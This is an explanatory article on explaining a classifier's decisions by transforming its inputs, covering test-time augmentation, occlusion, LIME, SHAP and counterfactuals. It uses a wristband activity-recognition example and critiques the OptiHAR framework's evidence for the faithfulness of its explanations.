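# Explaining a classifier's decision by transforming its input at prediction time

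## What it means to explain a decision by changing the input

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It might label an email as spam or not spam, identify the breed of a dog in a photograph, or predict whether a loan applicant is likely to repay or default. Most classifiers are models fitted to data. Engineers gather examples whose correct class they know, then adjust the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers match the known ones. The finished model may be very accurate, but people can't tell by reading its numbers why it sent a particular email to the spam folder.

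One family of explanations changes the input and leaves the model alone. Someone alters a copy of a photograph, runs the model on the copy, and checks whether the answer changes. If the label "pomeranian" disappears when a gray patch covers the dog's face but remains when the patch covers the lawn, the natural conclusion is that the model used the face and ignored the lawn. That conclusion is often right, but it can be wrong because of how the altered copy differs from the examples the model learned from.

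### An example from the wrist

Suppose a wristband's accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes, and a model must label each ten-second window of readings as walking, standing or cycling. *CAPTURE-24* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes a real version of this task, with recordings from 151 people who wore such a device on the dominant wrist for about a day. The device took 100 readings a second on each axis, so a ten-second window is a grid of 3 by 1,000 numbers. Participants also wore a camera around the neck that took a picture every 20 to 40 seconds, and annotators used the pictures to identify what each person was doing. The benchmark has ten classes, including sleep and riding in a vehicle, but the example here uses only three.

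For each window, the model computes one number per class, called the class score. A final step usually makes the scores positive and scales them to add up to one, so people read them like probabilities. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. For example, if a window scored 0.60 for cycling, 0.35 for standing and 0.05 for walking, the predicted class would be cycling.

Every possible window is a point in a space of 3,000 dimensions. The model divides this space into regions, each with its own label. The decision boundary between regions is the set of inputs at which the two highest class scores are equal. A window gets a new label when a change moves it across this boundary. If a change lowers the score for cycling to 0.48 and raises the score for standing to 0.47, the label stays the same even though the model's output has changed a lot.

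The training distribution is the underlying pattern of which kinds of window occur in the training data and how often. CAPTURE-24 recorded people going about an ordinary day, and sleeping, sitting and standing make up more than 60 percent of the activity. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that the training data did not contain, such as readings from a device on a dog's collar. A window of exact zeros on all three axes is another example, because an accelerometer on a motionless wrist still registers gravity and would read zero only in free fall. The model has no output for rejecting such a window, so it still returns a label such as walking, standing or cycling.

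### Augmentation during training and after it

A transformation is a defined change to an input, such as blanking a segment, adding noise or removing color, and the altered copy is called a variant. Machine-learning engineers made variants long before anyone used them for explanation. In data augmentation, they add variants to the training set with the same labels as the originals, so that the model learns to give the same answer to both. For example, a recording of cycling with slight noise added is still a recording of cycling, so it keeps that label. Chan and colleagues tried four such transformations, including jittering, which adds small random noise, and time warping, which stretches some moments and squeezes others.

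Augmentation can also be used after training. Prediction-time augmentation, which most of the literature calls test-time augmentation, means classifying variants of an input along with the input itself, usually to improve accuracy. *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues, 2020) cites an influential early image classifier that averaged ten predictions for each picture, from five crops and their mirror images. Combining predictions is meant to keep one unlucky crop from determining the result. If s(x) is the list of class scores for an input x, and x₁ to x_N are the versions being classified, the combined score is [s(x₁) + … + s(x_N)] / N. When a model returns only labels, a majority vote often replaces the mean, as *Exploiting Test-Time Augmentation in Federated Learning for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) describes.

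Averaging predictions over transformed copies of an input usually improves accuracy, but less consistently than the practice's popularity suggests. Across two image collections, Shanmugam and colleagues found a net gain in accuracy nearly everywhere. Yet for one common network, a little over a third of the labels that averaging changed were wrong after the change. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (Medeiros, 2026) reports that accuracy on small medical images fell in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, in one case from 87.0 to 55.4 percent. The transformations were mild, such as mirror images, small rotations and modest shifts of color. Accuracy dropped sharply with a single variant and recovered only partly as more were averaged. Averaging should have removed most of the error if it were random, so Medeiros takes this as a sign that the variants differed systematically from the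 unaugmented images on which the models had trained. Including the original image in the average reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

These images measured 28 by 28 pixels, so even a 15-degree rotation changes a large fraction of the pixels, and the size of the effect may not carry over to larger images. Still, the labels changed even though a slide of bowel tissue rotated by 15 degrees shows the same tissue and loses nothing a pathologist would call evidence.

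Averaging treats disagreement among the variants as noise to smooth over, but an explanation uses that disagreement as data. A flip occurs when a variant's predicted class differs from that of the original input. For example, adding noise to the cycling window might leave the prediction as "cycling", while blanking seconds four to six changes it to "standing". The difference between the two outcomes is evidence about the model, but it still has to be interpreted.

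### A question about the model, not the world

Blanking a feature and running the model again tests the counterfactual claim that the answer would have been different without that feature. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a loan applicant who is told that the bank refused because their income was £30,000, and that it would have agreed at £45,000. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score if those variables had taken other values and all the rest had stayed constant.

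Wachter and colleagues take the underlying pattern, "If q were false, S would not believe p," from the philosophy of knowledge. A sentence of this form describes S, and it can be true even when S is badly mistaken about the world. For example, someone might trust a colleague because he is a Capricorn. If he were not a Capricorn, they would not trust him, even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty.

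For example, let S be the wristband model, and suppose that riding on a road leaves a fine vibration in the readings. If filtering out the vibration changes the model's answer from "cycling" to "standing", then the answer depended on the vibration. Reliance is the degree of that dependence. It does not follow that vibration is what makes an activity cycling, since the wearer was on a bicycle whether or not the readings were filtered.

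Conversely, a feature can matter in the world without being used by the model. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a simple model on health-survey records from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. They deliberately left out body mass index, so changing it could not alter the model's output. One method of assigning importance still gave body mass index credit, because the method respects correlations in the data and body mass index is correlated with the features the model uses. Another method, which changes features independently of one another, gave it none.

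Chen and colleagues call the independent method "true to the model" and the correlation-respecting one "true to the data", and argue that the choice depends on the purpose. A refused applicant wants to know about the bank's model, while a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response uses a model only as a means of learning about the biology. Explaining a classifier's decision means answering a question like the applicant's. But Chen and colleagues also note that changing one feature while holding the others fixed can produce combinations of values that no real person has, and the explanation then depends on the model's outputs for those combinations.

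A counterfactual can describe the model correctly without being good advice. *Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) gives the example of a farmer who acts on a counterfactual by moving to higher ground to improve a predicted crop yield. Moving also changes other variables, so the predicted yield may end up the same.

*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes counterfactuals as always truthful about the underlying model, because they use its actual predictions, while other methods approximate its decision boundary. This advantage is real but limited, because a prediction shows how the model classified a variant of the input, but not why.

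### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

A faithful explanation correctly describes what the model's output depends on. A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing, and an explanation can easily be one without the other. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94 percent accuracy on messages held back from training. For one message, their method traced the prediction to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class. These words are an absurd basis for telling atheists from Christians, but the explanation was useful because it exposed a classifier that would fail elsewhere. An explanation that listed "God" and "church" instead would have looked sensible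 and hidden the fault.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, for instance when a judge relies on it to weigh a prediction of reoffending. They also argue that people cannot detect unfaithfulness by inspecting an explanation, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Usefulness does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would trust the nicer-looking highlights, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with the model's computation.

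An explanation must still be tested against the model itself. A common test erases the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the decision changes. If the explanation also came from erasing parts of the input, and erasure is misleading, the test may be misleading in the same direction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, in which different tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary with the task and the model.

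### Where the method comes from

The dog example at the beginning comes from Zeiler and Fergus (2013), *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They slid a gray square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position, which yields an occlusion map. One picture kept the label "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but the label became "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left its ball in view. Three years later, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which blanks random subsets of an input's parts, records the model's score for each variant, and fits a weighted sum to those scores, giving more importance to variants close to the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts with no features known and adds them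 one at a time. A feature's effect can depend on which others were added before it, so SHAP averages the effect over every possible order.

Counterfactual explanations look for a change to the input, usually the smallest, that yields a different answer. Wachter and colleagues name a method by David Martens and Foster Provost as their closest forerunner. It removed words from web pages until a classifier stopped labeling them as adult content. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed how much of this work shares a single idea by describing 26 methods, including occlusion, LIME and SHAP, as ways of simulating the removal of a feature. Augmentation to improve accuracy developed largely separately until Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Human Activity Recognition*, proposed using the same variants both to vote on the label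 and to explain it.

### Why a flip is ambiguous

Covert and colleagues trace feature removal back to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every circumstance but one. Blanking part of a window does not quite meet that condition. Setting seconds four to six of the cycling window to zero removes the original readings and also adds a flat line, so the variant differs from the original in two ways.

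If the label changes to "standing", the blanked segment was critical to the decision under the rule that Huang and colleagues use. That may be correct, since the road vibration may have been strongest there and the model may rely on it. But a person standing still also produces flat stretches, so the zeros may have added evidence for standing that was not in the recording. Or the window may have started near the decision boundary, for example with cycling at 0.48 and standing at 0.47, in which case nearly any disturbance could have changed the label.

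The variant may also resemble nothing in the training data, so that its label is close to arbitrary. Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, observe that every model they tested has to return some class, even for an image of one solid color. They also tried several masking values on a photograph of an ibex, looking for the smallest set of pixels that would keep the label "ibex" with everything else masked. The set changed with the masking value, and none of the sets included any part of the animal. A systematic shift in predictions caused by how the input is blanked, rather than by the loss of information, is called missingness bias.

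Huang and colleagues acknowledge that when a transformation played no part in training, it is hard to tell whether a prediction changed because the variant resembles another class or because the model is unfamiliar with such inputs. For the wristband, the only visible result is the word "standing". The model would return that word whether it had relied on the missing vibration, responded to the flat line, switched from a near tie between classes, or received a kind of window that its training data did not contain.

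## From one input to a set of predictions and an explanation

A single flip can't separate these possibilities, but comparing several alterations of the same window can help. If blanking the middle changes the answer but blanking the beginning or the end does not, the flat line alone is unlikely to be the cause, because all three variants contain one. Prediction-time augmentation already produces a set of variants to compare.

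### The procedure

The procedure needs only the model's answers, so it works with any classifier. Let x₀ be the original input.

1. Choose a pool of transformations with definite settings, such as "set seconds five to six to zero".
2. Draw N transformations from the pool and apply each one to x₀. This gives the variants x₁ to x_N.
3. Run the model on all N + 1 inputs and record the predicted classes, y₀ to y_N.
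4. Return the class that occurs most often among y₀ to y_N as the final prediction.
5. List the variants for which yᵢ differs from y₀. These are the flips, and the transformations behind them are the raw material of the explanation.

Suppose the wristband model from earlier receives a ten-second window of walking. The ten invented variants below use the three transformations from Huang and colleagues' framework. Jitter adds random noise, Clip cuts out a stretch of time and fills the gap with a straight line, and SegmentOut sets a stretch of time or a whole sensor axis to zero.

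| Input | Transformation | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ | none | walking |
| x₁ | Jitter, weak | walking |
| x₂ | Jitter, weak, new random draw | walking |
| x₃ | Jitter, strong | cycling |
| x₄ | Clip, seconds 1 to 3 | walking |
| x₅ | Clip, seconds 4 to 6 | standing |
| x₆ | Clip, seconds 7 to 9 | walking |
| x₇ | SegmentOut, seconds 1 to 2 | walking |
| x₈ | SegmentOut, seconds 5 to 6 | standing |
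| x₉ | SegmentOut, seconds 8 to 9 | walking |
| x₁₀ | SegmentOut, vertical axis, whole window | standing |

"Walking" gets seven of the eleven votes, "standing" three and "cycling" one, so the final prediction is "walking". Two of the four flips occur when the stretch between seconds five and six is replaced, each time with a different filling. The same fillings elsewhere in the window did not change the label, which is reasonable evidence that the model relied on something in that second. The flip for the vertical axis is weaker evidence, because no variant blanks a different axis for comparison. The fourth flip came from strong noise, which may have hidden a detail that the model used or may have looked like vibration from a road. Four of the ten seconds were never clipped or blanked separately, so the explanation includes nothing specific about them.

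Averaging the scores can give a different result from counting votes. If three versions of a window score 0.51, 0.51 and 0.05 for walking, with the remainder going to standing each time, walking wins the vote two to one. But its mean score is 0.36, so the average favors standing. Averaging, unlike voting, takes into account how confident each prediction is, so one very confident prediction can outweigh two narrow ones.

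### The framework for activity recognition

Huang and colleagues call their framework OptiHAR, where HAR stands for human activity recognition. Common explanation methods highlight the regions of an input that influenced a prediction. This works poorly on sensor data because a highlighted stretch of acceleration readings, unlike a highlighted face or wheel in a photograph, means little to most people. The researchers therefore looked for transformations that people can understand and that resemble faults in real sensors.

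Jitter imitates sensor noise by adding to each reading a random number from a bell-shaped distribution, normal(0, α·σ²), where σ² is the variance of that sensor's signal and α is 0.1. The scaling is meant to suit sensors with different ranges. Huang and colleagues do not specify whether the second number in the brackets is a variance or a standard deviation, which affects how strong the noise is. If it is a variance, as in most statistics textbooks, the noise has a standard deviation of about 32 percent of the signal's. If it is a standard deviation, as in many programming libraries, the figure is 10 percent for a signal with a variance of one. Huang and colleagues take a flip under jitter as evidence about the frequencies a model uses, although ordinary random noise is spread over all frequencies.

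Clip and SegmentOut imitate data lost during recording or transmission. Clip has a ratio of 0.2, or two seconds of a ten-second window, and fills the gap with a straight line to keep the window at the length the model requires. SegmentOut has a ratio of 0.1.

The pool consists of 50 transformations with randomly chosen settings. Each round of training applies a random subset of them to the training data, and prediction draws from the pool again. The paper does not define two further settings, N₁ = 20 and N₂ = 10, but they are probably the numbers of transformations drawn for each training round and each prediction, respectively. If so, and if the three kinds are equally common in the pool, a typical prediction uses about three SegmentOut variants. Together these can blank at most 30 percent of the window's duration, unless they blank whole sensors. That may be enough for a vote, but it leaves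 gaps in the explanation.

Huang and colleagues set two conditions for valid use. First, every transformation used for prediction must also have been used in training, and they call augmentation that meets this condition "competitive". Second, augmentation must not create more similar samples than the average number of samples per class, so that these samples do not distort how the model treats unaltered inputs. They give reasons for both conditions but report no experiment that breaks either one.

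### What the accuracy tests measured

The tests used five public collections of sensor data. DSADS covers daily and sports activities by eight people, and HAPT has phone recordings of 30 people, including transitions such as sitting down. OPPO covers four people doing household actions such as opening a fridge. PAMAP2, with nine people, and RW, with 15, cover everyday activities and exercise.

Huang and colleagues built three kinds of neural network. The first, a convolutional network, slides small pattern detectors along the signal. The second adds an LSTM, which carries information forward from one moment to the next. The third, a transformer, relates every moment in the window to every other.

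They trained a model on all participants but one, tested it on the person left out, and repeated this for every participant. People walk differently, so this is a better guide to performance on a new wearer than testing on people who also appear in the training data. They ran everything with five random seeds and averaged the results.

They measured performance with the macro F1 score. For each class, precision is the share of windows given that label that belong to the class, and recall is the share of the class's windows that the model labels correctly. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and the macro score averages F1 over all classes, so rare activities count as much as common ones. The formula printed in the paper omits the factor of 2, which would limit scores to at most 0.5, so the reported scores must come from the usual version.

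| Network | Method | DSADS | HAPT | OPPO | PAMAP2 | RW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Plain | 0.837 | 0.802 | 0.407 | 0.701 | 0.702 |
| | Augmentation in training only | 0.834 | 0.797 | 0.402 | 0.700 | 0.752 |
| | CAWR only | 0.859 | 0.788 | 0.392 | 0.800 | 0.686 |
| | Full framework | 0.906 | 0.832 | 0.463 | 0.829 | 0.80 |
| Convolutional with LSTM | Plain | 0.818 | 0.790 | 0.381 | 0.732 | 0.708 |
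| | Augmentation in training only | 0.831 | 0.801 | 0.378 | 0.752 | 0.757 |
| | CAWR only | 0.873 | 0.803 | 0.382 | 0.809 | 0.794 |
| | Full framework | 0.912 | 0.848 | 0.474 | 0.789 | 0.784 |
| Transformer | Plain | 0.804 | 0.795 | 0.387 | 0.735 | 0.682 |
| | Augmentation in training only | 0.795 | 0.799 | 0.331 | 0.730 | 0.687 |
| | CAWR only | 0.842 | 0.784 | 0.382 | 0.673 | 0.674 |
| | Full framework | 0.875 | 0.831 | 0.455 | 0.755 | 0.759 |

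The full framework beat the plain network in all 15 combinations, by 0.069 on average. For the convolutional network on DSADS, the score rose from 0.837 to 0.906. Huang and colleagues also compared the framework with ActivityGAN, a method that adds artificially generated sensor data to the training set. They report an average advantage of 4 percent on four of the collections and 13 percent on OPPO.

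Augmentation used only in training brought little gain. It lowered the score in eight of the 15 combinations and raised the average by 0.004. Chan and colleagues likewise found no benefit from jitter on their wristband recordings, though their other three transformations brought slight to moderate improvements.

The CAWR component did somewhat better, with an average gain of 0.017, but it is unclear what CAWR stands for. The paper's conclusion expands it as "Class-Aware Weight Regularization", yet CAWR has a "repeat period" of 50 in the experiments, and regularization normally has no such setting. A repeat period fits cosine annealing with warm restarts, a schedule that gradually shrinks the adjustments a model receives during training and then resets them to full size. This meaning is more likely because the same group used a cosine schedule for *Standardizing Your Training Process for Human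 Activity Recognition Models* (2024). The conclusion also expands DA as "Domain Adaptation", although it stands for data augmentation earlier in the paper. The printed web address for the source code is incomplete, so it does not help resolve the question.

The two separate gains add up to about a third of the full framework's advantage. The rest may come from the vote, from how the parts work together, or from bagging, which Huang and colleagues list in their conclusion as a further ingredient. Bagging usually means training several models on random resamples of the data and combining their answers. Huang and colleagues did not test the vote on its own, so its contribution is unknown, even though the explanation depends on the same predictions as the vote.

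### What the explanations rest on

None of these scores measures whether an explanation is faithful. The only evidence on faithfulness is a figure showing one window of data, with a line for each of the three directions of acceleration. Blue shading marks the frequency range to which the model was most sensitive, red shading marks the crucial segments, and dashed lines mark segments the model did not need. Huang and colleagues did not test whether the marked segments determined the model's answer, compare them with those selected by another method, or ask users whether the figure helped.

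The meaning of the red shading depends on what Clip does, which the paper describes in two ways. In the description of the method, Clip removes a segment and interpolates across the gap. In the description of the illustrated window, it selects a portion of the data as the model's input. Removing a segment tests whether the prediction depends on it, while keeping only that segment tests whether it is sufficient. Suppose a step in second two and another in second five would each be enough for "walking". Both would look irrelevant if removed one at a time, because the remaining step preserves the label, but each would look crucial if it were the only one kept. The red shading follows the second description, since Huang and colleagues say the marked information is sufficient alone.

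Speed is the framework's clearest advantage. The transformer took 0.296 seconds to classify 6,629 HAPT windows, and the full framework increased that by 9.8 percent, to about 0.325 seconds. Huang and colleagues say that other explanation methods for time series usually need 10 to 20 seconds per explanation. They did not time any in this paper, but Huang's 2024 dissertation, *Advancing Model Explainability in Pervasive Computing*, reports figures of that order, about 26 seconds for SBXAI and about five for MCXAI.

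The 9.8 percent figure depends on hardware that can process many inputs at once. Shanmugam and colleagues note that the computation required by a simple implementation grows in proportion to the number of variants. On a small chip inside a wristband, ten variants plus the original could take close to eleven times as long as the original alone. The slower methods also do more work because they search for the segments that matter, whereas OptiHAR draws its variants at random.

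The framework seems to have no later version. The preprint record for Huang and colleagues lists a single version, from 21 August 2024, and no journal or conference publication. The dissertation's list of publications omits it. The dissertation does include a different explanation method, from *ExTea* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which searches for short segments that preserve the model's answer when everything else is set to zero.

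Huang tested ExTea by starting from a blank recording and restoring readings in order of their estimated importance until the model gave its original answer. OptiHAR lacks this kind of test. On a collection of hand gestures, with a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), ExTea needed 12 percent of the readings and LIME needed 49 percent. The comparison favors ExTea because its search optimizes for preserving the answer on an otherwise blank recording. Any distortion that blanking causes also affects the result. Still, the test gives a number that can be compared across methods, though Huang did not include OptiHAR.

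### Using one vote for two purposes

The disagreement that an explanation needs also determines how far averaging reduces the error. Kimura (2021), in *Understanding Test-Time Augmentation*, sets out the mathematics. Let f₁ to f_m be the model's scores for m versions of an input, f̄ their mean, and y the correct score. With equal weights,

(y − f̄)² = (1/m) Σ (y − fᵢ)² − (1/m) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)².

The squared error of the mean prediction is the average squared error of the versions' predictions minus their variance. For a given average squared error, the mean is more accurate when the predictions disagree more.

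Suppose the correct score for walking is 1, the original window scores 0.9, and two variants score 0.7 and 0.2. The mean is 0.6, so its squared error is 0.16. This is lower than the average squared error of the three versions, which is about 0.25, but far higher than the original's 0.01. Kimura's theorem guarantees only that the mean's error is no higher than the versions' average error. The original alone may do better when some variants have lost the evidence for the correct class.

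Kimura also shows that averaging m versions would divide the average error by m if their errors were unrelated and centered on zero. But all the versions pass through the same model, and Kimura expects their outputs to be highly correlated. Seven votes for "walking" therefore support that label much less than seven independent predictions would.

#### Correct predictions that averaging makes wrong

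Shanmugam and colleagues examined why averaging had made correct labels wrong and found that the errors followed patterns. Their standard set combined mirror images, five crops and three levels of zoom to make 30 versions of each photograph. Crops favored small or off-center objects, so one picture's label changed from "palace" to "dome". Zooming in on an Egyptian cat emphasized its fur, and the label changed to "tabby".

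In a collection of flower photographs, averaging predictions across crops improved accuracy most for roses and reduced it most for bougainvilleas. The texture of rose petals survives cropping and distinguishes roses from similar flowers. Bougainvilleas have a distinctive white stamen, which some crops left out. The resulting errors are a defect of the crops when the goal is accuracy, but they can also help explain the model's decision. If the prediction changes for crops without the stamen but not for crops with it, that is evidence that the model relies on the stamen.

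Shanmugam and colleagues responded by fitting a weight for each transformation, or for each pairing of a transformation with a class, on images with known labels. For one small network on the flower photographs, accuracy was 90.3 percent without variants, 90.5 percent with a plain average and 92.6 percent with fitted weights. They then tried a wider set of 128 transformations. Crops, shifts and blur received high weights, while the weights for cut-outs, brightness, contrast and shearing fell to zero. Cut-outs, which blank a patch of the image, are the closest equivalent of SegmentOut, so fitting the weights for accuracy removed the kind of variant that occlusion explanations depend on.

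#### When the variants outvote a better answer

Medeiros's results on medical images show that using variants can greatly reduce accuracy. With 50 variants, a small convolutional network fell from 88.1 to 59.6 percent accuracy on images of bowel tissue. A larger network fell from 95.7 to 85.7 percent on blood cells. The only improvement was on skin lesions, from 74.2 to 75.8 percent. Majority voting and weighting by confidence gave results similar to plain averaging, so combining the predictions differently would not have solved the problem.

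The choice of transformation mattered more. For the larger network on blood cells, 25 variants with altered colors or blur gave 90.1 percent, compared with 88.1 percent for rotations, crops and mirror images and 85.4 percent for a mixture of both kinds. Medeiros attributes much of the harm to batch normalization, a step in many networks that rescales values using averages recorded during training, which no longer fit when the inputs change. Recomputing the averages on altered blood-cell images cut the larger network's loss at ten variants from 7.2 to 1.3 points, but doing the same on bowel tissue made the results worse. Batch normalization cannot be the whole cause, because two simpler models without it also lost about eight and nine points on blood cells.

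Including the unaltered image helped most when there were few variants. With one variant, it reduced the small network's loss on bowel tissue from 37.0 to 8.6 points. The benefit shrank with ten or more variants because they dominated the average. If OptiHAR uses ten variants, the original likewise has only one of eleven votes. However, OptiHAR's losses should be smaller because it trains on the transformations it later uses, whereas Medeiros trained on unaltered images.

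Even without a loss of accuracy, the shared vote can return a different label from the one the explanation is about. Suppose six of the ten walking variants had come out as "standing". The vote would return "standing", although the model labelled the unaltered window "walking". The six flips would then explain a "walking" label that the wearer never receives. Adding more variants that blank the crucial second would sharpen the explanation but also make this reversal more likely.

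#### Separating the variants by purpose

One remedy is to let transformations that should preserve the correct answer contribute to the prediction, and to use those that remove possible evidence only for the explanation. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) uses the first kind to locate blood vessels in images. Its method processes the original image, two mirror images and three rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. It reverses each transformation in the output, takes the average as its prediction and uses the variance at each pixel as a measure of uncertainty. Because these transformations lose no pixels, disagreement among the outputs shows that the model is unstable under changes that should not matter, rather than that evidence is missing.

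Other recent work also uses the disagreement between predictions instead of averaging it away. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) combines agreement among altered copies with the change in confidence to score how reliable a prediction is. *Mutual Colormap Dependence* (2026) applies a related idea to biomedical images shown in different colors. Its measure is the entropy of the averaged scores minus the average entropy of the separate ones. Entropy is high when the scores are spread evenly over the classes and zero when one class has all of the score. If the model gives 0.5 to walking and 0.5 to standing for both versions of an input, the measure is zero because the model is equally unsure both times. If it gives 1 to walking for one version and 1 to standing for the other, the averaged scores are again 0.5 and 0.5, but the measure reaches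 its maximum for two classes.

For the wristband, weak jitter could be used for both the vote and a stability check, and SegmentOut only for the explanation. The stability check would also help in interpreting the explanation, because if weak noise alone often turns "walking" into "standing", the same flip after blanking second five is poor evidence that the model relied on that second.

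## Which feature each transformation tests

A changed label doesn't by itself show which feature the model relied on, even when weak noise leaves the label unchanged and a near tie is therefore unlikely. Suppose setting second five of the recording to zero changes "walking" to "standing". The model may have relied on the step taken in that second, on the average tilt of the wrist, or on neither, if the zeros themselves looked like standing. A changed label is evidence for one feature only to the extent that the transformation removes that feature and leaves the rest of the input unchanged.

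No common transformation does this perfectly. The table sets out the usual ones, first for sensor recordings and then for photographs.

| Transformation | What it removes | What it also disturbs | What a flip suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanking a segment | Every reading in that stretch | Adds a flat line and a jump at each end | Something in that stretch mattered |
| Cutting and interpolating | Movement inside the gap | Adds a smooth ramp | Movement mattered more than average level |
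| Adding white noise | Nothing outright, but hides faint detail | Adds energy at every frequency | The label is fragile, for an unknown reason |
| Filtering out a frequency band | Variation at those frequencies | Can add ripples near sudden events | That band mattered |
| Converting to grayscale | Hue | Borders between equally bright colors | Color mattered |
| Smoothing | Fine surface detail | Thin or faint edges | Texture mattered |
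| Shuffling patches | The arrangement of parts | Adds seams and breaks edges | Shape mattered |
| Repainting a concept, such as the background | Its usual appearance | Nearby pixels, if the outline is wrong | The usual appearance mattered |

### Blanking a stretch or bridging it

Gravity makes the vertical axis of a motionless accelerometer read about 1 g, so setting part of that signal to zero creates a drop of 1 g within a hundredth of a second and an equal rise at the other end. Sudden jumps contain energy at many frequencies, so zeroing a second of walking may also add something that resembles two knocks. If engineers have rescaled the readings so that each sensor averages zero, setting the signal to zero replaces it with its average value, and the jumps are usually smaller.

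Interpolation avoids the jumps by drawing a straight line from the last reading before the gap to the first one after it. If the wearer takes two steps a second, interpolating over a two-second gap removes about four steps from the signal. A slow tilt of the wrist over the same two seconds stays almost unchanged, because a straight line approximates it well.

This difference makes the two transformations useful together. If blanking a stretch flips the label but interpolating across it does not, the lost steps are not enough to explain the flip, since both variants remove them. The tilt or the jumps are more likely causes. If both transformations flip the label, as they did for the walking window, the lost movement is the more likely cause, although both variants also contain an unnaturally smooth stretch.

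Neither transformation shows which kind of movement mattered. Blanking second five removes the slow swing of the arm, the impact of the foot and perhaps a fine vibration all at once. Separating them requires a transformation that acts on frequency.

### Why white noise does not test high frequencies

Any window of readings can be written as a sum of waves, and the Fourier transform computes the strength of each one. A ten-second window with 100 readings a second contains waves from 0.1 to 50 hertz (cycles per second), plus a constant level. An arm's swing appears among the slow waves and road vibration among the faster ones.

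Huang and colleagues use jitter as a test of frequency. By their formula, this jitter is white noise, so its expected power is the same at every frequency.

The proof is short. Let e₁ to e_n be independent random numbers with mean zero and variance v. Their Fourier component at frequency k is

E_k = Σₜ eₜ · exp(−2πikt/n).

The power at that frequency is |E_k|². Expanding the square gives products of pairs of noise values. The product of two different values averages zero because they are independent, so only the n products of a value with itself remain. In each of these, the exponential factors multiply to one and the squared value averages v, so the expected power is n · v at every frequency.

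White noise can still hide high frequencies more than low ones, because body movement is usually weaker at high frequencies. Suppose a signal has a variance of 1, with 0.95 of it below 5 hertz and 0.05 above. Jitter with a variance of 0.1 puts a tenth of its power, 0.01, below 5 hertz and the other 0.09 above. The signal then has 95 times the power of the noise in the low band, but only just over half its power in the high band.

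If the label flips, it is reasonable to suspect the loss of fine detail, but the added noise may instead have looked like road vibration, as in the earlier flip to "cycling". Jitter as Huang and colleagues' formula defines it therefore could not have identified the frequency range shaded in their figure. They describe jitter as noise "of a specific frequency", so they may have confined it to one band, but they do not explain how.

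### Noise in one band, and bands taken out

Noise becomes a test of frequency when a filter confines it to a narrow band. In a picture, frequency means the number of light-dark alternations across the image, so broad outlines have low frequencies and fur has high ones. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) applied this technique, called critical band masking, to object recognition. The technique comes from research on hearing.

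In one experiment, 14 people and 76 neural networks sorted 1,100 photographs into 16 categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. Each photograph was turned gray, reduced to 20 percent contrast so that strong noise would not push pixels beyond black or white, and given noise in one of seven frequency bands. Each band was an octave wide, so its top frequency was double its bottom one. The experiment measured the noise level in each band at which accuracy fell to 50 percent. If a little noise in a band greatly reduces accuracy, recognition depends on that band.

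People were sensitive to a range of frequencies about one octave wide. The networks' range was two to four times wider, so noise that barely affected a person's recognition could make a network misclassify the picture. However, the pictures were unusual inputs for the networks. Even without noise, only 20 of the 76 networks got more than half the pictures right unless the researchers rescaled the pixel values to match the networks' training data.

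Band-limited noise still adds a pattern while it hides one. Frequency masking avoids adding noise by removing the band instead. Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024), in *FreqRISE*, developed a version for time series that needs only the model's outputs. It applies the Fourier transform to a recording, sets a random half of the frequencies to zero, converts the result back into a recording and runs the model on it. After N such variants, the relevance of frequency f to a class is

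R(f) = [1 / (N · p)] · Σ s(xₙ) · mₙ(f),

where s(xₙ) is the class score for variant n, mₙ(f) is 1 if that variant kept the frequency and 0 if not, and p is the chance of keeping it, here 0.5. In effect, R(f) is the average score among the variants that kept f.

The researchers tested this on artificial signals for which they knew the right answer. Each signal was a sum of many waves, and its class depended only on which of four key frequencies it contained. There were 16 possible combinations, so their model must have used all four frequencies to reach 100 percent accuracy. They then checked how many of the key frequencies in each signal an explanation ranked at the top.

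For a model trained on nearly noiseless signals, FreqRISE found 100 percent of the frequencies that determine the class, and two methods that trace the output back through the network each found 99.1 percent. For a model trained on noisy signals, FreqRISE still found 100 percent, while the other two fell to 52.4 and 63.8 percent. This is strong evidence that masking can recover such frequencies when they are few and sharply defined.

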